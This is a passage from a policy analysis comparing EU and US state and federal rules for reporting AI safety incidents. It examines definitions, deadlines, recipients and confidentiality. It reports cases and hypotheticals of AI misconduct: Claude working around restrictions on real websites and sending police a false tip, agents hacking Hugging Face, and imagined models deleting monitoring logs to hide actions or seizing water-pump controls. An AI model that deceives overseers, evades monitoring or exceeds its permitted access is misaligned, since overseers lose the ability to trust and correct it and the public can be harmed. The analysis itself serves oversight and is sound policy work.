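The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the code, companies report data on near misses only as background to an actual incident, when they can reasonably connect the two. Near misses that never lead to harm would therefore produce no incident report, even though the AI Office might learn more from ten of them than from one case in which someone was hurt.

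A signatory that missed the five-day deadline would break its commitment under the code, but not necessarily the law. The Digital Omnibus notes that codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. To prove a breach of the Act, the Commission would have to show undue delay, though it would presumably use the code's deadlines as a guide.

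### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and medical devices, whatever the size of the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the company that provides the system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the member state where the incident occurred. The company must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within the time limits in the table.

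Those limits run from the day the company learns of the incident, even if it doesn't yet know that its system was responsible, which is stricter than the code. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid runs on another company's general-purpose model, and a failure does irreversible damage to the grid. The system's maker has two days from learning of the failure, while the model's developer has two days from learning that its model was involved, which could be weeks later. The system's maker can send an incomplete report first and finish it afterward. It must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect the search for causes.

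If the organization using the system can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours, it takes on the provider's reporting duties itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets authorities notice harmful patterns.

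The Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, changed who receives some of these reports. If the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report goes to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, so a report about the power grid would still go to the national authority.

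The Omnibus's more important change was to delay the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. It moved their starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the starting date of Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The reporting duty will therefore probably have no effect until December 2027.

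### What the Commission can enforce now

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine for a model's developer is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the European Commission examine a model directly. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

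These powers could partly make up for the weakness in the incident definition, because the Commission can look for deceptive behavior that a developer had no duty to report. Developers have more time to bring older models into line with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the deadline for models released before August 2, 2025 is August 2, 2027.

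## Deciding what must be reported

The EU's AI Act requires a report about a general-purpose model only after serious harm has occurred. American drafters have mostly tried to require reports earlier, but they disagree about how much earlier.

Suppose a water utility lets a frontier model run its treatment software. A reporting law could apply at any of four points:

- Harm: the model adds far too much chlorine, and residents fall ill.
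- A dangerous event without harm: the model gives itself access to pump controls that the utility had closed to it, but does nothing with them.
- A near miss: the model orders the overdose, but the chlorine tank happens to be empty.
- A dangerous capability: the developer's testers find that the model could take over such controls, though it has never done so.

A statute can make a type of dangerous event reportable, such as the theft of model weights, regardless of what the thieves would have done with them. A near miss counts because of how close it came to causing harm, so applying a near-miss clause always requires a judgment about what would probably have happened.

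| Text | Harm | Dangerous event | Near miss | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Catastrophes, and injuries from weight theft or loss of control | Only deception of the developer | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Catastrophes | Weight theft, loss of control, deception of the developer | No | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not listed as such | Attempts to evade control, weight theft | Yes, if only luck prevented harm | Cyberattack, weapons, AI research |

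### The definition the three states share

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets into, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
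- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly repeat this definition almost word for word. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that could have covered breaches by outsiders and alarming behavior by the models, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

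New York and Illinois require a developer to report once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's law required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Suppose engineers find gaps in a model's logs and think the model probably deleted the entries to hide dangerous behavior, though a software fault could also explain the gaps. The developer would be expected to report at that point in New York and Illinois, but in California it could argue that it was still investigating.

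The shared definition may miss some incidents that kill people. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with expert help from a frontier model and kills 12 people. Nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The incident would then have to qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A regulator could argue that the risk of a mass killing materialized, even though fewer people died than might have. The developer would reply that such a risk materializes only when the toll passes 50, which is closer to the text.

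Malfunctions are also hard to classify. If a model misreads a sensor at a chemical plant and the leak kills 60 people, the death toll meets the threshold. But the model hasn't helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or done anything resembling murder, so the state would have to argue that someone had lost control of it.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, uses the same template as the enacted law but covers more kinds of incidents. It would include any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, whether or not it injured anyone, and any loss of control that injured nobody but showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Large chatbot providers would also have to report a minor's death or injury linked to their chatbots. For catastrophes, the bill would resolve the argument about the nerve agent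 in the developer's favor, because it includes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion in the definition of the incident itself. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) restates the enacted definition, which has none of these changes.

### The FRONTIER Act and a theft without injuries

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, formally the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), keeps the states' four categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts, as does any loss of control. Deception of the developer still counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The June draft also required no actual harm, but FPF found that it left out deception. Restoring that category was important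 because a model that hides what it is doing may give no other warning.

The bill also slightly changes the states' definition of catastrophic risk. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, and its test is whether the model's help was unavailable to the public instead of whether it was "expert-level". Developers might find the federal test easier to apply because they can search for published instructions, while there is no fixed standard for expertise.

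Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to copy all the weights of Cedar's newest frontier model, and network records show that the complete file left the company. Both federal bills would clearly require Cedar to report the theft, but none of the three state laws would, because it has not resulted in death or bodily injury. If the thieves used the model six months later to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, Cedar would then have to report the theft, but it would be too late for the state to warn hospitals.

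The two federal bills could apply differently if the facts changed slightly. If Cedar's staff cut off the intruder after he opened the weight files but before he copied them, the FRONTIER Act would still apply because he had gained unauthorized access. If he never reached the files, only the AI Incident Reporting Act might apply, and only if Cedar reasonably judged that the attempt "had a credible prospect" of success. Neither bill would cover a clumsy phishing email. If an employee published the weights by mistake, the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably apply because it covers evidence that weights have been "materially compromised". Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to argue that the publication was an unauthorized exfiltration.

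Removing the injury requirement also makes the meaning of "loss of control" much more important, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't define the term. It could mean that the developer can no longer stop or correct the model, which would be rare, or that the model did something its developer had not authorized, which might happen whenever a coding agent ignores an instruction. The bill doesn't direct the Under Secretary to define the term either, so companies might have to wait for a court to define it.

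Trahan's November 2026 revision of the bill extends reporting to near misses, critical infrastructure, and incidents that the developer should have known about, according to her office's summary. The last change may matter most. Under the July text, the duty depends on facts the developer learns, so a company that barely monitors its models has less to report than a careful one. A should-have-known rule would remove that advantage. It would also put pressure on smaller frontier developers, which no state act requires to have a procedure for discovering incidents. But warning signs often look obvious after an accident, so cautious lawyers may report anything that could later look like one.

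### Reporting what a model can do

The AI Incident Reporting Act has the broadest list. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, reportable activity includes seven things:

- behavior that suggests the model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators, getting around safeguards, resisting shutdown or gaining access it shouldn't have
- theft of weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that the model is trying to copy its own weights out
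- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks
- evidence that the model can, when unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for national security or public safety
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons otherwise beyond their reach
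- circumstances in which a listed incident or harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation

The main argument for including capabilities is that it can give Commerce an earlier warning than a list of events can. In the nerve agent example, the developer would have to file a report once its testers found that the model could give such help, which might be months before the attack. Commerce could use that time to ask about the model's safeguards.

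The bill treats a capability as though it were an event. The duty to report begins when a developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred", but a capability doesn't occur on a particular day. Developers test many versions of a model during training. If ten successive versions could all help with cyberattacks, the bill doesn't specify whether the developer must file one report or ten.

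The requirement is also somewhat circular, because the Secretary's coverage thresholds depend on the same capabilities. Most covered models would therefore have a reportable capability as soon as they were covered, and Commerce would often learn little from the first report that it hadn't already used to designate the model. A regulation could solve both problems by requiring one report for each capability, and another only when a new version was materially more dangerous.

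More surprisingly, the bill's list of reportable incidents has no general category for harm, although Moran described the bill, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, as applying "when something goes wrong". The malfunction at the chemical plant would not be reportable, even though 60 people died, because the model was not trying to evade control and no listed capability was involved. The Secretary could add such accidents by regulation, but they belong in the statute.

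The near-miss clause applies when harm was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent to do harm. A developer would have to report that its model gave a student complete instructions for a nerve agent, even if the student had no intention of using them.

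The word "only" greatly reduces the number of reports. Suppose a developer has five safeguards against weapons requests, and four fail but the fifth blocks the answer. This clause does not require the developer to report that, because a safeguard worked. This spares companies from reporting every blocked request, of which there may be thousands a day. But it also leaves out cases in which all but one safeguard failed, and other developers could learn a lot from those. A better clause would cover them too.

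### Behavior provoked in tests

Developers deliberately give their models chances to misbehave during testing. A tester might leave a monitoring program unprotected and give the model a task that is easier to finish if it turns the program off. If developers had to report every model that misbehaved in such a test, the most thorough testers would file the most reports, and companies would have a reason to test less. The American texts therefore exclude some of this behavior from reporting, but their exclusions differ.

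Suppose a developer runs 20,000 tests in a month that try to get a model it already sells to deceive its testers, and the model does so in 400 of them. Engineers also catch the model deceiving them three times during ordinary work. California excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so the developer doesn't have to report the 400 cases. Of the other three, it has to report only those that show materially increased catastrophic risk.

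The AI Incident Reporting Act's exclusion is narrower. It applies only if the behavior came solely from a test designed to elicit it, the model is not "in production deployment", and the behavior does not indicate similar behavior in deployment. "In production deployment" could refer to the model as a product or to the copy being tested. If it refers to the product, the exclusion doesn't apply to a model already on sale, and all 403 cases could be reportable. If it refers to the tested copy, which serves no customers, the developer can leave out the 400 test cases as long as they don't indicate similar behavior in deployment. The three cases from ordinary work suggest that at least some of the 400 do.

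The first reading would discourage companies from testing a model after its release, when many more people depend on it. The Secretary should adopt the second reading in the bill's compliance guidelines. The condition about similar behavior is still worth keeping, because without it a developer could learn from tests that its model was likely to deceive people in real use and have no duty to tell anyone. California's wording allows this. A California developer could also describe most of its safety testing as designed to elicit deception, and the state would have little basis to disagree.

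The FRONTIER Act's exclusion applies only to deception. If researchers ask a model to break out of a sealed computer system and it succeeds, a literal reading of the Act could make this a reportable loss of control, even though the researchers planned the exercise and could switch the model off. California's law avoids this problem because its loss-of-control category requires an injury. Congress could extend the exclusion to staged escapes in which the model reaches nothing outside the test.

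Excluding test results from the AI Incident Reporting Act's items on weapons and cyberattacks would not make sense. Tests are the usual way to discover a capability, so almost nothing would be left to report.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

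In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, and the false tip was not reportable under its definition. Nobody was injured, and the tip was far from catastrophic. The deception category did not apply either, because it covers deception "against the frontier developer", and this tip could only have misled the police.

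The other cases come somewhat closer to being reportable. A model that works around a restriction may be subverting its developer's controls, but California also requires deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. If Claude openly used a different route to finish a task, it deceived nobody. If it hid the workaround from Anthropic, the company would still have to decide whether the behavior made a catastrophe more likely. The results would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws. Their lower standard of certainty wouldn't change the results, because the doubt is about what counts as an incident, not about what happened.

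Under the FRONTIER Act, the workarounds would arguably be reportable as a loss of control. The argument is stronger when a model ignored an explicit restriction, so the false tip is a weaker case unless Claude had to get around a restriction to send it. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and if Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws would require a report about anything it did.

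The AI Incident Reporting Act would clearly cover some of the workarounds if the Secretary had designated the models involved. Its first item includes attempts to "circumvent safeguards" and sets no minimum level of danger. The exclusion for tests couldn't apply to anything Claude did during ordinary internal use. It also wouldn't apply to an evaluation of another skill, such as web research, because nobody designed that evaluation to provoke a workaround.

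The false tip is only arguably reportable under this bill. The bill covers a model that deceives "evaluators or operators", and the police were neither. The government might argue that a model that sends false statements to the police undermines its operators' ability to control it. The near-miss clause probably doesn't apply, because one false tip probably didn't pose a serious risk to public safety, even if treating the tip as spam could count as the conduct of a third party.

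The table gives the likely answer for each example, assuming that the law covers the model.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and injures nobody | No | Clearly | Clearly |
| Claude works around a restriction during internal use | Only if it deceived Anthropic and raised catastrophic risk | Arguably | Clearly |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | Arguably, but weakly | Arguably |
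| A terrorist kills 12 people with a model's help | Doubtful | Doubtful | Clearly, as a capability |
| A malfunction kills 60 people | Arguably | Arguably | No, unless the Secretary adds it |

A law about catastrophes can reasonably ignore one false tip, but it has less reason to ignore the workarounds, because a model that repeatedly gets around restrictions on harmless websites may do the same where the stakes are higher. Anthropic published the pattern, but on these facts California's incident rule probably would not have required it to, so another company could have kept it private.

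### Too many reports or too few

Other industries have had trouble with both missing reports and more reports than anyone could use. Aviation provides the best argument for requiring reports of near misses. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew. A reporting law limited to actual harm would not have covered the United incident. The government responded to the crash by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others now file about 100,000 confidential reports a year.

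Collecting data on near misses doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other near the airport. In 85 cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the data. A House bill would order an audit of why the FAA's systems failed to identify the danger, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7613*. The version in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026) has a section on both notification of close encounters and analysis of the data.

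Evidence from cybersecurity shows both underreporting and overreporting. After secretly gaining access to the Hive ransomware group's systems in 2022, the FBI found that only about 20 percent of the group's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Britain had the opposite problem after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, with a broad duty to report breaches and very large fines. That September, the country's Information Commissioner's Office said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. About a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to an official, that they weren't required to report anything.

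US medical device law has a useful definition of a near miss. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer doesn't have to work out whether luck or a safeguard prevented harm the first time. But this definition doesn't help if the manufacturer never learns of the malfunction. In 1986, when hospitals had no federal duty to report, the General Accounting Office found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals were also less likely to report the more serious problems.

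These cases suggest that under-reporting is worst where reporting is voluntary or the person who sees the problem has no duty to report it, and that over-reporting is worst when a duty is new and vague and the fines are high. AI reporting has some of the conditions for both. Customers who run a model may see its failures first, but none of the American texts requires them to tell anyone. A term like "loss of control" could also make developers report trivial events. Because there are few frontier developers, officials could hold regular calls with all of them to discuss what is worth reporting. Britain's regulator could never have done this with every organization that holds personal data.

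The number of reports could still become unmanageable because AI agents complete so many tasks. Suppose five developers' models each complete 10 million tasks a day, and a model works around a restriction in one task in a million. That makes 50 incidents a day, or 18,250 a year. If an official spent four hours on each report, the office would need about 40 full-time staff for this category alone. Even 200 reports a year of thefts, serious escapes and near misses would take less than half of one person's time.

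A broad definition is therefore practical only if the law doesn't treat every incident alike. Developers could individually report thefts of model weights, deaths and serious injuries, near misses that would probably cause serious harm if they recurred, and any unauthorized action by a model on someone else's systems. For minor workarounds inside the company, they could report counts, rates and a few typical examples. Legislators could add these figures to the regular summaries of internal-use risk that the state laws already require from large developers. If a model's rate of workarounds rose tenfold after an update, officials would see the increase without reading thousands of reports.

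## Deadlines, recipients, confidentiality and penalties

Suppose Cedar, the largest of the three invented companies, lets its employees use its newest frontier model to write software. At 9:00 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers discover that the model has been deleting entries from its monitoring logs to hide some of its actions. The model did this without being provoked by a test, and the engineers conclude at once that it materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception is a critical safety incident under the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover it if the Secretary of Commerce had designated the model.

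### Five deadlines for one incident

The table shows the rules that would apply if Congress enacted both federal bills without displacing the state laws. California's deadline comes from the copy of the statute in the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act.

| Law or bill | Starting event | Time allowed | Cedar's deadline | Recipient |
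|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 9:00 a.m., March 4 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| New York | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 9:00 a.m., March 4 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 9:00 a.m., March 4 | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
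| AI Incident Reporting Act | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | March 8 | Secretary of Commerce |
| California | Discovery | 15 days | March 16 | Office of Emergency Services |

The AI Incident Reporting Act allows at most seven days for the first report, and the Secretary could require it sooner. California's 15-day deadline is much longer than the 72 hours in SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

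After 72 hours, Cedar would probably know that the model had deleted log entries, but not what the model did during the missing periods. After 15 days, it might know both. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a short first report to give early warning and a longer one later to give a full explanation. Cedar would have to send supplemental reports as it learned more, and these would include what it was doing to reduce the risk.

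The state laws require only a short, plain statement of what happened, and they allow amended reports but don't require them. Cedar could therefore send New York and Illinois a few sentences on March 4 and never explain the cause. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require any known or suspected attacker, vulnerability or safeguard failure, and any implications for national security or public safety. A report that identified the failed safeguard would be far more useful to officials. New York's office can consider requiring further information after an incident, and the Under Secretary could add to the FRONTIER Act's list by regulation.

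### What starts the clock

Engineers usually learn what happened in stages. Suppose a monitoring program flagged the missing entries at 9:00 a.m. on February 15, but nobody opened the alert. At 3:00 p.m. on February 26, an engineer had enough evidence to show that the model had probably deleted them to hide something. The team confirmed this at 9:00 a.m. on March 1.

California's deadline is still March 16 if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours began on February 26, so Cedar has six hours left when it confirms the incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act's deadline moves to March 5. Under the should-have-known rule in Trahan's November revision, the 72 hours might run from the unread alert. Cedar would then have missed its deadline on February 18, eleven days before it confirmed the incident.

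The starting event matters even more when an investigation takes longer. If Cedar had needed until March 20 to confirm the deception, its California deadline would have moved to April 4, while its Illinois deadline would have stayed at March 1. California sets no time limit for the investigation, so a company that would rather not report has a reason to investigate slowly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced the same problem when it required public companies to disclose material cyberattacks. Companies have four business days to disclose an attack after deciding that it is material, but they must decide without unreasonable delay. California could adopt a similar condition.

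A smaller problem is that New York's wording leaves the start of the deadline unclear. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Cedar could argue that it may use the later date, but a court would probably apply the earlier one. Developers nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before they make a determination, so the second clause would have almost no effect if the later date applied. The new office could settle the question by regulation.

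The two federal bills start the reporting period at different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the developer has facts that would justify a belief that something reportable has happened, whether or not anyone has drawn that conclusion. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, which seems to require an actual belief. Neither bill specifies whose belief counts. Courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs, so the engineer's conclusion on February 26 might be enough even if she told no manager until Monday. A company would be wise to put in writing whom employees must tell, and how quickly.

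A separate duty to maintain adequate monitoring would address unread alerts more directly than a should-have-known rule. The reporting clock could then start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers cannot report incidents they do not detect, and in October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

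### When someone is in danger

Suppose the engineers also discover on March 1 that the model used the missing periods to gain control of a water utility's chlorine pumps. If this poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Cedar must tell an outside authority by 9:00 a.m. on March 2.

The three state laws let Cedar contact any authority that suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, but the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires it to contact a law enforcement agency. That requirement makes sense for a theft, but a state drinking-water regulator could shut off the pumps sooner than the police could, and calling only the regulator wouldn't satisfy the bill. None of the five texts requires Cedar to call the utility, though it would be sensible to do that first.

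In New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the deadline for an ordinary report runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but the 24-hour deadline for emergencies runs only from when it "discovers" the danger. A company that thought people were probably at risk, but hadn't confirmed it, could argue that it still had 72 hours to report. Drafters should start both deadlines at reasonable belief, because emergencies call for a lower standard of certainty than routine reports.

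The FRONTIER Act also requires the 72-hour report "except as provided in" the emergency paragraph. Read literally, this could excuse a developer that has called the police from reporting to Commerce at all. The federal office with the most expertise would then not receive reports of the most urgent incidents. Congress probably meant to require both. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the ambiguity by requiring the emergency call in addition to the normal report.

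The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves the deadline for emergency reports to the Secretary, who must require faster reports to the Commerce Department of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". That phrase could include an attack on a payment system that threatened no one's life, which the 24-hour rules elsewhere don't cover. The bill wouldn't require notice to anyone who could intervene directly in an emergency.

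### Who reads the reports

The states have chosen different kinds of agencies to receive incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services knows how to coordinate a disaster response but has had little reason to study how language models behave. It is gaining some of that knowledge from Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 and now works there. New York chose its financial regulator, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the regulator's new office can also write rules. In Illinois, Cedar must report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, so the official who can sue learns of an incident as early as the emergency agency does.

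The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce. An attorney general who opted in could also sue a developer for breaking the federal reporting rules, after notifying federal officials where feasible. If the U.S. Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. This would let states enforce the rules if a federal administration were reluctant to.

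California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also let the public submit reports, although officials don't have to review them. A customer who saw a model take over a pump could alert the government before the developer did. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no channel for public reports.

### What the public and legislators learn

State officials send lawmakers and the governor anonymized yearly summaries, but no state has to publish individual reports. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The New York and Illinois summaries must include any changes to the law that officials recommend. The FRONTIER Act would require a summary for Congress and the president by January 2028. Cedar's March 2027 incident might therefore first appear in a January 2028 summary, as one of a handful of unnamed cases.

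Anonymity will be hard to keep because there are so few developers. If only one company had a serious incident in a year, almost any detail might identify it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would not require a yearly summary. Besides the 48-hour notice of urgent reports, the Secretary would have to inform the same ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each supplemental report within 30 days. Congress would not have to be told about a first report that involved no imminent danger and had no follow-up. This is probably an oversight, because Congress would hear least about incidents that developers did not fully explain.

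There are no official figures yet on how well reporting works. California's system is the only one of the five in operation, and *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center web page that links to the reporting portal, gives no count of reports.

A low number in California's first summary would not show that few incidents occurred. The state said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener, the law's author, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier, stricter bill. Ziosi concludes that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

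California may soon require more. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

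### Keeping a report secret

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt them from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for confidential reports and limits access to officials who need to know, but its freedom-of-information exemption covers only material from the separate program in which licensed organizations assess very large developers. If a journalist requested Cedar's incident report, Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. These would probably protect much of the report but perhaps not all of it. A state attorney general who had opted in would also have a copy, and that state's public-records law might require its release. Congress could solve both problems by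 extending the exemption to incident reports, including copies that states hold.

A public-records exemption doesn't keep a report out of court. Suppose Cedar leaves its model running after March 1, and in May the model disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The patient's family sues and wants to prove that Cedar had known for two months that the model was hiding its actions. Cedar's report would be strong evidence, and nothing in the state laws or the FRONTIER Act specifically prevents the family from demanding it before trial and showing it to a jury.

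The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would bar anyone from using a report as evidence, or demanding it in discovery, in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same protection would cover messages and documents that the company created solely to prepare the report. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Because this rule would also bind the states, it is a limited form of preemption.

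The bill makes exceptions that let the Secretary use a report to enforce the reporting act itself and let any agency use one to respond to a danger. It also doesn't shield the developer from liability that someone can prove with independently obtained information. The family could still demand the original logs and the messages engineers exchanged on the morning of March 1, because Cedar didn't create those solely for the report. It could also question the engineers under oath. But the family would first have to suspect that there was something to look for, and it couldn't learn that from the report because the report is secret.

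### Candor and accountability

The argument for this protection is that companies write more openly when their words can't be used against them. Cedar could satisfy California's requirement for a short plain statement by writing "The model deleted log entries during internal use." The report would be more useful to officials if it added "We skipped a test that would have caught this," but a careful lawyer would remove that sentence if a jury might read it.

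The argument against protection is that a company could report a danger, keep selling the model, and then withhold the best proof of what it knew from the people it hurt. Protection also does less for candor when reporting is compulsory, since the company has to disclose the basic facts anyway. The analysis should be protected more strongly than the facts, because protection mainly encourages companies to explain why the safeguard failed and who had doubts.

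As drafted, the AI Incident Reporting Act's protection is too broad in three ways.

- It covers late reports. If Cedar concealed the incident until a newspaper exposed it in September and filed the next day, its report would have the same protection as a prompt one.
- It may cover lies. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is normally a crime, but a prosecution for that crime would enforce a different law, so the ban on using the report in criminal cases against the developer would seem to apply. Prosecutors could still use the report against the individual who wrote it.
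- It leaves unclear what counts as independent. If Commerce reads Cedar's report and then obtains the logs by subpoena, Cedar could argue that the report led officials to them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court required prosecutors who had compelled testimony under immunity to prove that their evidence came from a separate source. A court that applied a similar test here could make an early report very valuable to a guilty company.

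Congress could fix these problems by protecting only timely and truthful reports, and by stating that existing records remain usable however investigators find them. It should also require companies to preserve those records.

### Evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

In the government's first attempt at confidential aviation reporting, in 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collected the reports itself. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the next year. NASA removes identifying details, then puts many of the reports in a public database. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, and usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

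The large number of reports pilots file is weak evidence for protecting AI companies, because the reporting system shields individual pilots, who could lose their livelihoods, and excludes accidents and crimes. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The law bars the board's conclusions about probable cause from damages suits, but families can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law on the aviation model would therefore protect reports of near misses and worrying behavior much more than reports of deaths, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act protects them all equally.

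Aviation also suggests that it matters who receives reports. Commerce would collect AI reports, decide which models the law covers and fine companies for breaking it, much like the FAA in 1975. A separate office with no enforcement role could receive voluntary reports from engineers, remove identifying details and share the lessons with other developers. Because there are few developers, the office would have to remove more detail than NASA does.

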